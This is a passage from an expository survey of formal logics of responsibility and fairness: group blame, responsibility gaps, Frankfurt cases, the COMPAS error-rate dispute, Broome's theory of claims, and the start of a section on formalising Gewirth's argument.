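Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their definition has trouble with groups. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish anyway, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. No fisherman could noticeably change the probability of this outcome, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0. We also can't say that they should have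 had other beliefs, because their predictions were correct.

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each fisherman still has some responsibility, but the degree is small. If all 100 overfish, 90 others must stop before one fisherman becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/91.

Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by assessing the group first. They replace the individual's alternative actions with the results the group could have achieved by coordinating, for instance by lobbying for catch limits or installing sensors. The cost now includes the difficulty of coordinating. If the fishermen have no common language, coordination may be so difficult that even the group has little blame, but the group has a lot if a meeting in the village hall would have been enough.

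Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the total when members join the group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining. They show that only this way of dividing the blame has certain desirable properties.

Suppose an agreement would have reduced the probability of disaster from 1 to 0.1, and its extra cost was a quarter of N. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If the fishermen are all alike, each gets a hundredth of this, or 0.00675. An individual fisherman may find this no more troubling than 0, but the blame now adds up to a substantial total, for which a court or regulator could hold the group accountable.

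### Fish that nobody killed

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) instead count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it occurs and the agent had an action that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. They use the river example to show what follows from this definition.

If factory A has 20 kg of pollutant and factory B has 10 kg, and both dump it, only A is responsible for the fish dying, because only A could have saved them by holding back. If each has 10 kg, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish.

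If each factory has 20 kg of pollutant and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. So if one or both dump it, the fish die and nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call the set of such cases the responsibility gap.

The gap shrinks if B decides after A and knows what A did. If A holds back, B can save the fish, so B is responsible if it dumps. But if A dumps, nobody is responsible. B cannot save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might still have dumped.

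Jiang and Naumov close the rest of the gap with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. By not dumping, A could have ensured that B would be responsible if the fish died, so A is second-order responsible whenever it dumps. A more familiar example is a conference that fails to review a paper. The assigned reviewer is responsible, but if the organisers assigned nobody, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

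The table compares these verdicts with Chockler and Halpern's degrees, for factories with 20 kg each. The degrees assume that B's decision does not depend on A's.

| Who dumps | Responsible if they decide together | Responsible if B decides after A | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | nobody | A, second order | A 1, B 0 |
| Only B | nobody | B, first order | A 0, B 1 |
| Both | nobody | A, second order | A ½, B ½ |

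The first row is hard to accept. Factory A killed the fish single-handedly while B did nothing wrong, yet A is not responsible for killing them in the ordinary, first-order sense. The causal definition gives the expected answer because it keeps B's actual behaviour fixed and considers only what would have happened if A had held back. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, A is responsible only if it could have guaranteed the fish's survival whatever B did, and it could not. McNamara's example of the gunman and the gust of wind raised a related complaint about STIT logic, which counts someone as the agent of a harm only if they guaranteed that the harm would happen.

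If three factories, A, B and C, have 20 kg each and decide in that order, there may be no second-order responsible agent either. If A dumps, nobody could have ensured that someone would be responsible, and A is only third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of n agents acts once, in a fixed order, and some combination of actions avoids the bad outcome, then whenever the outcome occurs, somebody is responsible at some order up to n.

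However, the order of responsibility doesn't measure how serious a contribution was. Suppose factory A dumps 20 kg and nobody else dumps anything, so the harm to the fish is the same however many factories are on the river. If A is the only factory, it is first-order responsible. If one other factory decides after it, A is second-order responsible, and if two do, it is third-order responsible.

A common alternative assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. If A holds back while B and C both dump, this group consists of B and C, since they could have agreed not to dump. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then blame each other. Their definition singles out B, who could have ensured that C would be responsible for any harm.

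### How hard it is to check for gaps

Someone designing a decision procedure may want to know in advance whether it can leave a gap. The first-order condition for agent i is a formula of classical logic with quantifiers:

Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here γ means that the outcome is acceptable, and vᵢ is the action of agent i. The formula is true if the outcome is unacceptable but, given what earlier agents did, agent i had some action (∃) that would have made it acceptable whatever later agents did (∀).

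A procedure has no first-order gap if, for all combinations of actions that lead to a bad outcome, there is an agent with an action that guarantees a good outcome for all later actions. This condition has three alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", and each further order adds two. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete. This means it is exactly as hard as deciding the truth of arbitrary formulas with 2d + 1 alternating blocks that begin with "for all". Computer scientists know no efficient method for such problems and think they get harder with each added block.

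The result applies when a compact formula describes the procedure. If the designer writes out every possible course of events as a tree, a program can check for gaps in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But with 30 agents who each choose between two actions, the tree has more than a billion endpoints.

### Taking turns

Making people decide in sequence often reduces the gap, and Jiang and Naumov mention give-way signs as an everyday example. But it can also create the opposite problem, diffusion of responsibility, in which several people are responsible at once and each leaves the matter to the others. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study this problem in a second paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*.

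In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles form a team at a salsa competition, where a woman and a man from each team must appear in costumes of the same colour. Each of the three can wear red, white or blue, and they turn up in three different colours. If they chose independently, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If they chose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, either man could have matched Ann, so both are responsible. If they chose in the order Bob, Charles, Ann, the men could not form a valid pair, but Ann could have copied either of them. Only she could have guaranteed a match, so she alone is responsible and there is neither a gap nor diffusion.

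Having the parties decide in turn does not help in the other example. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor cannot save the prisoner. The board could not have guaranteed his survival either, since the governor might have refused. Reversing the order only exchanges their roles. Taking turns does not always remove diffusion either. Two factories with 10 kg each can both guarantee that the fish survive, even when one decides before the other.

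Checking that a procedure is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking that it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. Checking that it is free of both is only Π₂-complete, which is surprising because the combined check would seem at least as hard as the check for gaps. It is easier because, in a procedure with neither problem, once an agent is able to guarantee a good outcome, no later choice can affect the outcome. Otherwise a later agent could also be responsible. Clear accountability in this sense therefore requires that a single agent always decides the outcome.

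Another of their examples shows that this kind of responsibility can differ greatly from fault. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have avoided it by driving on, while the lorry driver is not because by then he could no longer have prevented it. Most people would blame the lorry driver, if anyone, for driving too close. The model leaves out that earlier choice and cannot represent that careful drivers brake at yellow lights.

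### Two cars on a snowy road

Agents can rarely guarantee an outcome when their actions can fail, so Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use probabilities instead. In their example, two cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash if neither stops. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. Neither car brakes, so they crash.

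To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib fix the behaviour of some of the cars and let the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely:

- If both cars stick to not braking, the probability of a crash is 1.
- If only car 1 sticks to it and car 2 brakes, the probability is 0.6.
- If only car 2 sticks to it and car 1 brakes, the probability is 0.2.
- If both are free to brake, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

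The Shapley value averages what each car's behaviour adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The total is 0.88, which equals the risk that the cars could have avoided together. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up in this way, so all avoidable risk is assigned to someone. Their method also gives sensible results for the river example. For two factories with 20 kg each, it assigns all the responsibility to A if only A dumps, and half to each if both do.

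Car 1 gets the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop. This makes sense if the snow caused the difference. It makes less sense if the owner of car 2 neglected the brakes, because the neglect reduces car 2's share. Here too, the result depends on where the model starts.

Mu and Najib add their measure to a temporal logic, so a model checker can test statements such as "car 2's degree of responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3". The check needs memory polynomial in the size of the input, as it does for a comparable logic without responsibility. They also let agents weigh their own responsibility against other rewards, and show how to compute strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. They hope their approach can contribute to formalising moral responsibility, but they do not claim to have formalised it.

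### Black, Jones and the poisoned drink

Much of this work relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In their second paper, Jiang and Naumov call it "Frankfurt's definition" of responsibility. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated the principle in a 1969 essay, but he did so to argue that it is false.

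Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner retell Frankfurt's counterexample. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will hand him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink for his own reasons, and Smith dies without Black doing anything. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, since Black would have made sure he did. Yet Jones seems fully responsible, because he acted exactly as he would have if Black had not existed.

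The definitions disagree about Jones:

- In Ramírez Abarca's theory he has no responsibility of any kind, because none of his actions would have guaranteed Smith's survival.
- In Jiang and Naumov's theory the case has the same form as the one in which factory A dumps and B, deciding second, does not. Jones is only second-order responsible, for not leaving it to Black to be responsible. If an automatic device replaces Black, even this disappears. Jones is then the only agent and Smith dies whatever he does, so the theorem that somebody is always responsible no longer applies.
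- In Mu and Najib's theory Jones gets half the responsibility if Black counts as an agent with a fixed plan, and none if Black is simply part of the environment.
- In the causal account Jones's poisoning is a cause, because Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned him and Black had still done nothing. Black in fact did nothing, so this requires no other changes, and Jones's degree of responsibility is 1. A modeller who rules out that Black would stand by, and includes his plan as a variable, must change the plan first, which reduces the degree to 1/2.

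For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Jones's blameworthiness depends on how likely Black was to succeed. If that probability is p and the poison is certain to work, Jones's blameworthiness is 1 − p, ignoring costs. It is 0 if Black was certain to succeed, even though Jones caused the death and intended it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and defend it with another example, in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army was certain to succeed, it seems reasonable not to blame Jones for the result. In practice nobody can be certain of that, so some blame remains. This argument is more convincing for the election than for the murder. If Black was 90% likely to succeed and Jones knew it, Jones's blameworthiness for poisoning Smith is only 0.1. If Jones knew nothing about Black, it is 1 by his own beliefs. A murderer could therefore reduce his blame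 by finding out that somebody else was ready to kill the victim if he didn't. The fishermen have the same excuse, that the outcome would have happened anyway, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the result disconcerting in that case.

Defenders of the principle can also describe more precisely what Jones is responsible for. He could not have prevented Smith's death, but he could have prevented Smith's death *by poison*. All the definitions take the outcome as an input, so defenders can change the outcome without changing the definition. If the outcome is death by poison, Jones is responsible by every definition. But enough detail makes almost any outcome avoidable. The lorry driver could not have prevented the collision, but he could have prevented a collision in which his horn was silent. Someone has to decide which details matter morally without help from the definitions.

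Another reply is that the story may be impossible, because Black has to know when to step in. If he waits until Jones has left the drink alone, then Jones was able to leave it alone, and in that respect he could have done otherwise. If Black relies on some earlier sign that shows infallibly what Jones will decide, the decision was already settled before Jones made it, and people who think that responsibility requires an open future will deny that Jones was responsible. STIT logic fits this reply well, because an agent in its models has a real choice only if more than one action is still possible. But the reply concerns only Jones's ability to refrain from poisoning. The definitions under which he is not responsible require the ability to prevent the death, which he still lacks.

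The remaining option is to agree with Frankfurt and give up the principle. The causal definition already does so in part, since its test is whether the death depended on Jones's act with Black's inaction held fixed, not whether Jones could have prevented it. But the principle needs a replacement, because inability is often a good excuse. If a valve jams at factory A and the pollutant pours into the river, the factory's discharge causes the death of the fish to degree 1, although the manager could do nothing about it. Frankfurt proposed that people are excused if they acted *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This excuses the manager but not Jones, on whom Black had no influence. A formal definition of this excuse would have to represent why an agent acted as well as what else the agent could have done.

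## Fairness: a criminal risk score and the theory of claims

Definitions of responsibility identify who has to answer for an outcome. Fairness concerns how one person's treatment compares with another's, and much of the recent argument about it started with software that scores criminal risk.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that the American criminal justice system uses to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the program's errors. According to *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025), ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as future criminals, and more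 likely to wrongly classify white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied the same year with a report subtitled *Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. Predictive parity means that a high score is equally reliable for both groups.

These two positions are compatible, because they concern different statistics.

### Three rates that cannot all be equal

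Suppose a program flags the defendants it expects to reoffend. We can measure its accuracy in several ways:

- Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- The true-positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags.

Each of these gives a criterion of fairness, which is that the rate should be the same for every group. Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 20%, and a program whose precision and true-positive rate are both 80% in each group:

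| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| True-positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

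This is not a quirk of the numbers. If precision is 80%, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, whatever the group. More generally, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders gives

false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision)/precision × r/(1 − r)

where r is the group's reoffending rate. If the groups have the same precision and true-positive rate, only the last factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. So when reoffending rates differ, the false-positive rates differ too, except in extreme cases such as a program that never flags anybody wrongly.

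We can equalise the false-positive rates, but only by giving up something else. If the program also flags 20% of the non-reoffenders in group B, while still catching 80% of the reoffenders, it flags 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so precision in group B falls to 50%. If we instead lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, the program can flag only 125 people in group A and misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders.

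Another criterion, demographic parity, requires the program to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

For the same reason, criteria for individuals can conflict with criteria for groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects get the same decision. In an example from Mendez and Kampik, six people apply for a loan, three from each of two groups, and two people in each group have the relevant qualification. If the bank lends to those four, it treats like applicants alike and accepts two thirds of each group. But if the third member of one group also qualifies, the bank has to treat like applicants differently or accept a larger share of one group, unless it lends to everyone or to nobody.

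### Fairness as a rule over time

A false-positive rate describes one batch of decisions. It does not show whether the program will be as fair next year, or what anyone ought to do if it is not. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, add time operators to SDL to address this. In their notation, □ means "always, from now on" (not "settled", as in STIT logic), ◇ means "at some time, now or later", and p U q means "p until q". Their models use a separate relation at each moment to pick out the acceptable worlds, so an obligation can begin or end.

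They call a system fair as long as it does not consider sensitive attributes, such as race, in its decisions. Their axioms about fairness, with words in place of their letters, are:

1. Ethical → □Fair. An ethical system is always fair.
2. Biased → ¬Ethical. A biased system is not ethical.
3. ¬Biased U Fair. A system shows no bias before it is fair.
4. ¬□(Fair in training → Fair in use). Fairness on the training data does not guarantee fairness in use.
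5. ¬Fair → Biased. A system that is not fair is biased.
6. Learns → (◇¬Biased in training ∧ ◇¬Biased in use). A system that keeps learning will at some time be free of bias in training, and at some time in use.

They derive ◇¬Fair → ◇¬Ethical from axioms 2 and 5, so a system that is ever unfair will at some time be unethical. Axiom 1 implies the stronger claim that a single future lapse makes the system unethical now.

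The language can express things that an error rate cannot, such as the difference between being fair now and staying fair, or a right to appeal at some later time. However, the axioms imply that no system is ever unfair. If a system is unfair at some moment, axiom 5 makes it biased at that moment, but axiom 3 allows no bias until the system is fair. Priya T.V. and Rao explain axiom 3 by writing that systems *should not* be biased before fairness mechanisms are in place, yet the formula has no obligation operator. Putting an O in front of it would solve the problem, since a system can violate an obligation.

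Under another axiom, any system is ethical if an external algorithm explains its decisions. Together with axiom 1, this implies that adding such explanations to a system makes it fair for ever. Priya T.V. and Rao say that some of their axioms describe an idealised system that meets its obligations, but neither of these two is restricted to such systems.

They then tested COMPAS and a loan-approval system on public datasets, using Z3, a solver that determines whether formulas can be true together. The properties they intended to test, and their results, were:

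| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | It may assess people who have prior offences | satisfied |
| COMPAS | It must make its assessments without using sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | It must not label people as reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | It must not label people without prior offences as reoffenders | not satisfied |
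| COMPAS | Anyone it labels as a reoffender may eventually appeal | satisfied |
| Loans | It must decide on every application | satisfied |
| Loans | It approves anyone with a high enough credit score or income | satisfied |
| Loans | It must treat similar applicants alike | not satisfied |
| Loans | It must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
| Loans | Anyone it rejects may eventually appeal | satisfied |

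They conclude that neither system is ethical, while adding that the results illustrate the method and are not claims about the systems as deployed.

The results are weaker evidence than they look, because several formulas do not match the properties in the table. Let s stand for "the system considers the person's sensitive attributes" and l for "the system labels the person a reoffender". The formula for the third COMPAS property is ¬P(s → l). By the definition of permission, this is equivalent to O(¬(s → l)), and so to O(s ∧ ¬l), which requires the system to consider everybody's sensitive attributes and label nobody a reoffender. The intended ban would be ¬P(s ∧ l).

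Correcting the formula would not be enough, because of how the predicates relate to the data. In the COMPAS test, s is true of a person exactly if the dataset lists them as African-American. The corrected ban would then forbid labelling any African-American defendant a reoffender, however long their criminal record. "The system assesses this person" is true exactly if the person reoffended, so the second property requires everyone who is not African-American to reoffend. Priya T.V. and Rao illustrate its failure with a person who had the lowest possible score, 1, but was recorded as reoffending. That looks like an ordinary wrong prediction and is no evidence that the program used race.

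The first loan property has the form O(d ∨ ¬d), where d means that the system approves the application. By necessitation, this holds for every possible bank, including one that never reads its applications. The formula about similar applicants compares only credit scores and incomes. A violation shows only that two similar people got different answers, although Priya T.V. and Rao interpret it as showing that gender was the reason. Any bank with a cut-off will produce such pairs if enough people apply, because some applicants will fall just above the cut-off and others just below it.

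The published algorithm also declares obligation and permission but includes no rules connecting them to each other or to acceptable worlds, so the check does not use the semantics.

Even with these problems fixed, the method would not settle the dispute about COMPAS, because none of the ten properties concerns error rates. The framework assumes that fairness consists in ignoring sensitive attributes, and it takes the list of those attributes as given. Priya T.V. and Rao change this list without explanation, treating the use of age as unethical in predicting crime but ethical in deciding on loans. They acknowledge that definitions of fairness are contested and often incompatible, and leave the conflicts to future work.

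### Fairness as a limit on knowledge

Deleting the column for race or sex from a dataset does not guarantee that a program stays ignorant of it. Belle (2023), in *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias*, therefore defines fairness partly by what an agent knows at each stage of a plan. K stands for knowledge, as in the nurse's case, and [d]p means that p is true after the sequence of actions d. (In STIT logic, square brackets contained an agent instead.)

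In Belle's example, a company gives its employees loans and promotions. One employee, here called Max, is eligible for a higher salary, and another, Ida, is not. An employee has a loan once the manager approves it, but a promotion leads to a high salary only if the employee is eligible. The agent knows who is eligible. It does not know who is male, but it can look this up.

Fairness through unawareness has two conditions. After the plan, the agent must know that it has reached its goal, and at no stage may it know of anybody that they are male:

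- [d]K(goal)
- ¬∃x K(Male(x)), before the plan starts and after each of its steps.

Approving both loans without looking anything up meets both conditions. The definition also covers some indirect knowledge, because in this logic agents know everything that follows from what they know. If the agent knows that Max went to a certain school and that only boys went there, it knows that he is male, and the plan fails the test. If the agent knows only a postcode that makes it 90% likely that a person belongs to some group, the plan would pass, since the logic has no probabilities.

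The second condition allows an agent that looks up Ida to know what it then learns, that she is *not* male. One could close this gap by also forbidding the agent to know of anybody that they are not male.

Belle's version of demographic parity requires the agent to know that all men and all women have received the good, which in the example means everyone. The statistical criterion is much less demanding, because a bank can satisfy it by lending to 30% of each group. But Belle's version separates knowing that every man has a loan from knowing who the men are, a distinction that a statistic cannot capture. After approving both loans, the agent knows that every man has one without being able to identify the men.

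Another definition considers only the people who meet some criterion, such as eligibility. If the manager promotes both employees, only Max gets a high salary. The plan still counts as fair under this definition, because every eligible man has a high salary and the same condition for women is met automatically when no woman is eligible.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a plan would still work if the person's sex had been different. Belle tests this by replacing the fact that Max is male in the theory with its opposite, then checking whether promoting him still leads to a high salary. It does, because he is still eligible. But if the company had made him eligible because he is a man, changing his sex in a causal model would also change his eligibility, which Belle's substitution leaves unchanged.

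Belle recognises that these definitions miss the imbalance in eligibility and proposes weak equity, a condition on the world itself, whatever the agent knows. It holds if at least one man and at least one woman are eligible. Otherwise, the planner must set aside the facts about who is eligible and find a plan that works without them. If the manager can also make people eligible, one such plan is to make both employees eligible and then promote both.

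This shows a tension within the theory. An agent that must not know anybody's sex cannot find out whether any woman is eligible, so somebody else has to check. Similarly, ProPublica could not have compared error rates by race without knowing the defendants' race.

Belle takes for granted which attributes deserve protection and which advantages both sexes should have, and does not argue for one definition over another. The definitions also cannot express the conflict over COMPAS, because they contain no rates and the agent's plans succeed with certainty, so there are no mistaken predictions to distribute. Belle suggests a logic with probabilities as the next step.

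### Claims in proportion to their strength

Choosing between the criteria requires an account of what fairness is for. The British philosopher John Broome developed an influential one, most fully in his 1990 paper "Fairness". It applies when people have claims to a good. A claim is one kind of reason to give a person the good, namely a duty owed to that person. A hospital might do more good by treating a famous scientist first, but this reason is a claim only if the hospital owes the scientist that priority. Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

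Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. The claims are equally strong because Romeo promised to repay both men, so he should satisfy them to the same extent. He has half of the 80 he owes, so Abram gets 10 and Benvolio gets 30.

The claims in this example differ in amount but not in strength. In another of their examples, Anna has worked on a joint project one day a week and Beta three, and the project is now worth 20. Each has a claim to a share of the same 20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

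Some goods cannot be divided. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's. If the kidney goes automatically to the patient with the stronger claim, the weaker claim counts for nothing. Broome recommends a lottery that gives the patients chances of 2/3 and 1/3. The loser gets no kidney but has had a chance in proportion to their claim, which Broome regards as a kind of partial satisfaction of that claim.

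A fair procedure is not always the right one. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to decide, but that the rescuer should save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

The most common objection is that this theory only compares people. Under it, Romeo could give Abram 5 and Benvolio 15, keep the other 20, and still treat them perfectly fairly. He could even give them nothing. Broome accepts this. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017), quotes him as writing that equal treatment of equal claims is perfectly fair even if the candidates get "none at all". Broome does think claims ought to be satisfied, but not as a matter of fairness.

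Wintein and Heilmann respond by adding a second dimension. Some claims are absolute, meaning the person should get the full amount whatever anyone else is owed. Abram's claim to 20 is absolute, while Anna's claim to a share of the project is not. In their theory, fairness first requires satisfying absolute claims as far as possible, without giving anybody more than they have a claim to, and proportionality comes second. The order matters if, for example, two creditors are each owed 20, one claim is three times as strong as the other, and 36 is available. Strict proportionality would pay the stronger claim in full and a third of the weaker one, leaving about 9 unspent. Their rule gives the creditors 20 and 16.

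Critics also object that nobody can measure the strength of claims precisely enough to set the lottery's odds, and that a losing ticket is arguably not a share of anything. The first objection seems less serious, since rough odds may still be fairer than ignoring the weaker claim. The second is harder to answer, because two patients with equal chances still end up with very unequal outcomes.

A deeper objection is that fairness may not be about claims at all. Tomlin argues in *On Fairness and Claims* (2012) that if Broome were right, fairness could not help determine who should have which claims, or guide the distribution of goods owed to nobody. Tomlin adds that people could then have no claim to fair treatment, and unfair treatment would not wrong them.

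### From a theory to a formula

Broome's theory favours one of the statistical criteria, equal false-positive rates, if we assume that everyone who will not reoffend has an equally strong claim not to be flagged. In the example, the program satisfies 400 of 500 such claims in group A (80%) and 760 of 800 in group B (95%). On this theory, fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally, so the gap in false-positive rates supports ProPublica's complaint.

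One way to equalise the rates is to flag another 120 people in group B who will not reoffend. This would make the treatment of non-reoffenders fairer on Broome's account, although it would help nobody in group A. It would be objectionable under Wintein and Heilmann's theory if the claims are absolute, because the program would satisfy fewer of them than before.

The assumption about claims is also open to dispute. Future victims have claims to protection, and if most crime happens within groups, those claims support equal true-positive rates. One could also argue that every defendant has a claim to an equally reliable score, which supports equal precision. Tomlin's point is that the theory ties the choice of formula to who is owed what, but cannot settle who is owed what.

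The theory of claims is also difficult to apply to groups. If 20% of a group is flagged, that is the rate for the group, not each member's chance of being flagged. Broome's lottery gives every claimant a chance, but a risk score depends on a person's record, so someone with a long record who will never offend again may have had no chance of a low score.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, offer a general procedure for turning an ethical concept into a statistic. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, which are more specific interpretations of it. They first work out what the concept should do for people in a given context and choose the conception that does this best. They then break that conception down into measurable elements and justify a metric, including the weight of each element if there are several.

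Their first example is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans, and the conception comes from Rawls. He held that social and economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, subject to fair equality of opportunity. Applying this requires knowing which decisions affect disadvantaged applicants most. Simulations by Liu and colleagues in 2018 suggested that the most harmful are false positives, here meaning loans that the bank grants and the borrower cannot repay. When the simulated bank aimed for demographic parity, it granted many such loans to the disadvantaged group, and in a substantial number of runs the harm from defaults outweighed the benefit of the extra loans. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore choose equal false-positive rates.

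The last step does not quite follow, because Rawls's principle concerns how well off the least advantaged are, not whether their error rate matches that of others. If the bank could help them more by giving them a lower false-positive rate than others, the principle would favour that. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that equal rates are very likely, but not certain, to produce the best result, and that when they do not, the bank should look directly at the disadvantaged group's financial position.

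The same conception of fairness may need several metrics, because it leads to different ones in different settings. In medical diagnosis, the worst error may be a false negative, which leaves a sick person untreated. In hiring, fair equality of opportunity takes priority, and what matters is whether an applicant's social background influences the decision. A lottery for jobs would satisfy demographic parity but still seem unfair, because people also expect the procedure to consider merit.

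Their other example, from a paper by Baumann and Loi, is insurance. It is meant to spread costs, and there are two ways to understand the solidarity this involves. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares all the risks equally, as in some health insurance. Under chance solidarity, only people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck. Suppose men cause £500 of damage a year on average and women £300. If there are as many men as women and everyone pays £400, women subsidise men by £100 each, which fits risk solidarity but not chance solidarity. Chance solidarity requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected damages, whatever their group. This criterion, called sufficiency, is the counterpart of equal precision.

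So Rawls's principle leads to one kind of formula for loans, and chance solidarity leads to another for car insurance. The two principles can also conflict within a single case, because the least advantaged might be better off if others subsidised their premiums. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect such conflicts to remain difficult in practice, and recommend that assessors at least state which conception they have adopted and why. They also note that the argument for equal false-positive rates relied on Rawls's influence, not on a defence of his theory.

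Someone who has chosen a conception of fairness still has to write it down correctly, and Mendez and Kampik provide a common format for this. A scenario consists of agents, resources and their attributes, such as how much an agent needs or how much a resource is worth. An outcome is a list of who receives what. A fairness measure assigns each outcome a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair). For example, equality gives 1 if everyone receives the same amount, and equity gives 1 if everyone receives at least what they need.

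Broome's formula is not among their examples, but it fits the format. For equally strong claims, the measure is 1 if the amount received divided by the amount owed is the same for everyone. If we treat the debts as needs, the three measures classify Romeo's options as follows:

| Abram gets | Benvolio gets | Equality | Equity | Proportional satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | fair | unfair | unfair |
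| 10 | 30 | unfair | unfair | fair |
| 5 | 15 | unfair | unfair | fair |
| 0 | 0 | fair | unfair | fair |

The objection to Broome is easy to see in the table, where the last three rows get the same verdict. Every option fails equity because Romeo doesn't have enough money to pay both debts. The format does not represent this shortage, so paying 20 and 60 would count as a possible outcome unless the modeller excludes it.

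Mendez and Kampik also propose a measure for programs like COMPAS, the size of the correlation, across all defendants, between belonging to the protected group and being wrongly flagged. It has two faults. An unbiased program scores 0, which in their format means "unfair", so one would have to subtract the result from 1. The measure also treats wrong flags as a share of all members of a group, rather than of those who do not reoffend. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20% in both groups of the earlier example. Then 100 of the 1,000 people in group A are wrongly flagged, compared with 160 of the 1,000 in group B, so the measure indicates a bias although the rates are equal.

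Their software, Tiles, builds measures from small connected blocks, and they prove that the block versions of equality and equity give the same results as the original formulas. Such a proof would not have revealed either fault in the COMPAS measure, because both faults are already in the formula.

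## Gewirth's argument from agency in a theorem prover

Broome's theory of fairness takes it as given who has a claim to what. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to establish some claims from scratch. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of contradicting themselves, that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. His Principle of Generic Consistency tells each agent to respect these rights in others as well as in themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

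1. I act voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. E is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, and others ought not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent has a right to their freedom and well-being.

Gewirth's argument, if it works, derives duties to other people from something no agent can sensibly deny. Philosophers have disputed it for decades. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can run automatic theorem provers and model finders. They added a stronger version in April 2019. They wanted to find out whether the conclusion follows, not to defend Gewirth.

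### Obligation as a function

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which extends classical logic to allow statements about all properties and all functions. This logic has no built-in symbol for obligation, so an embedding defines one using terms the logic already has.

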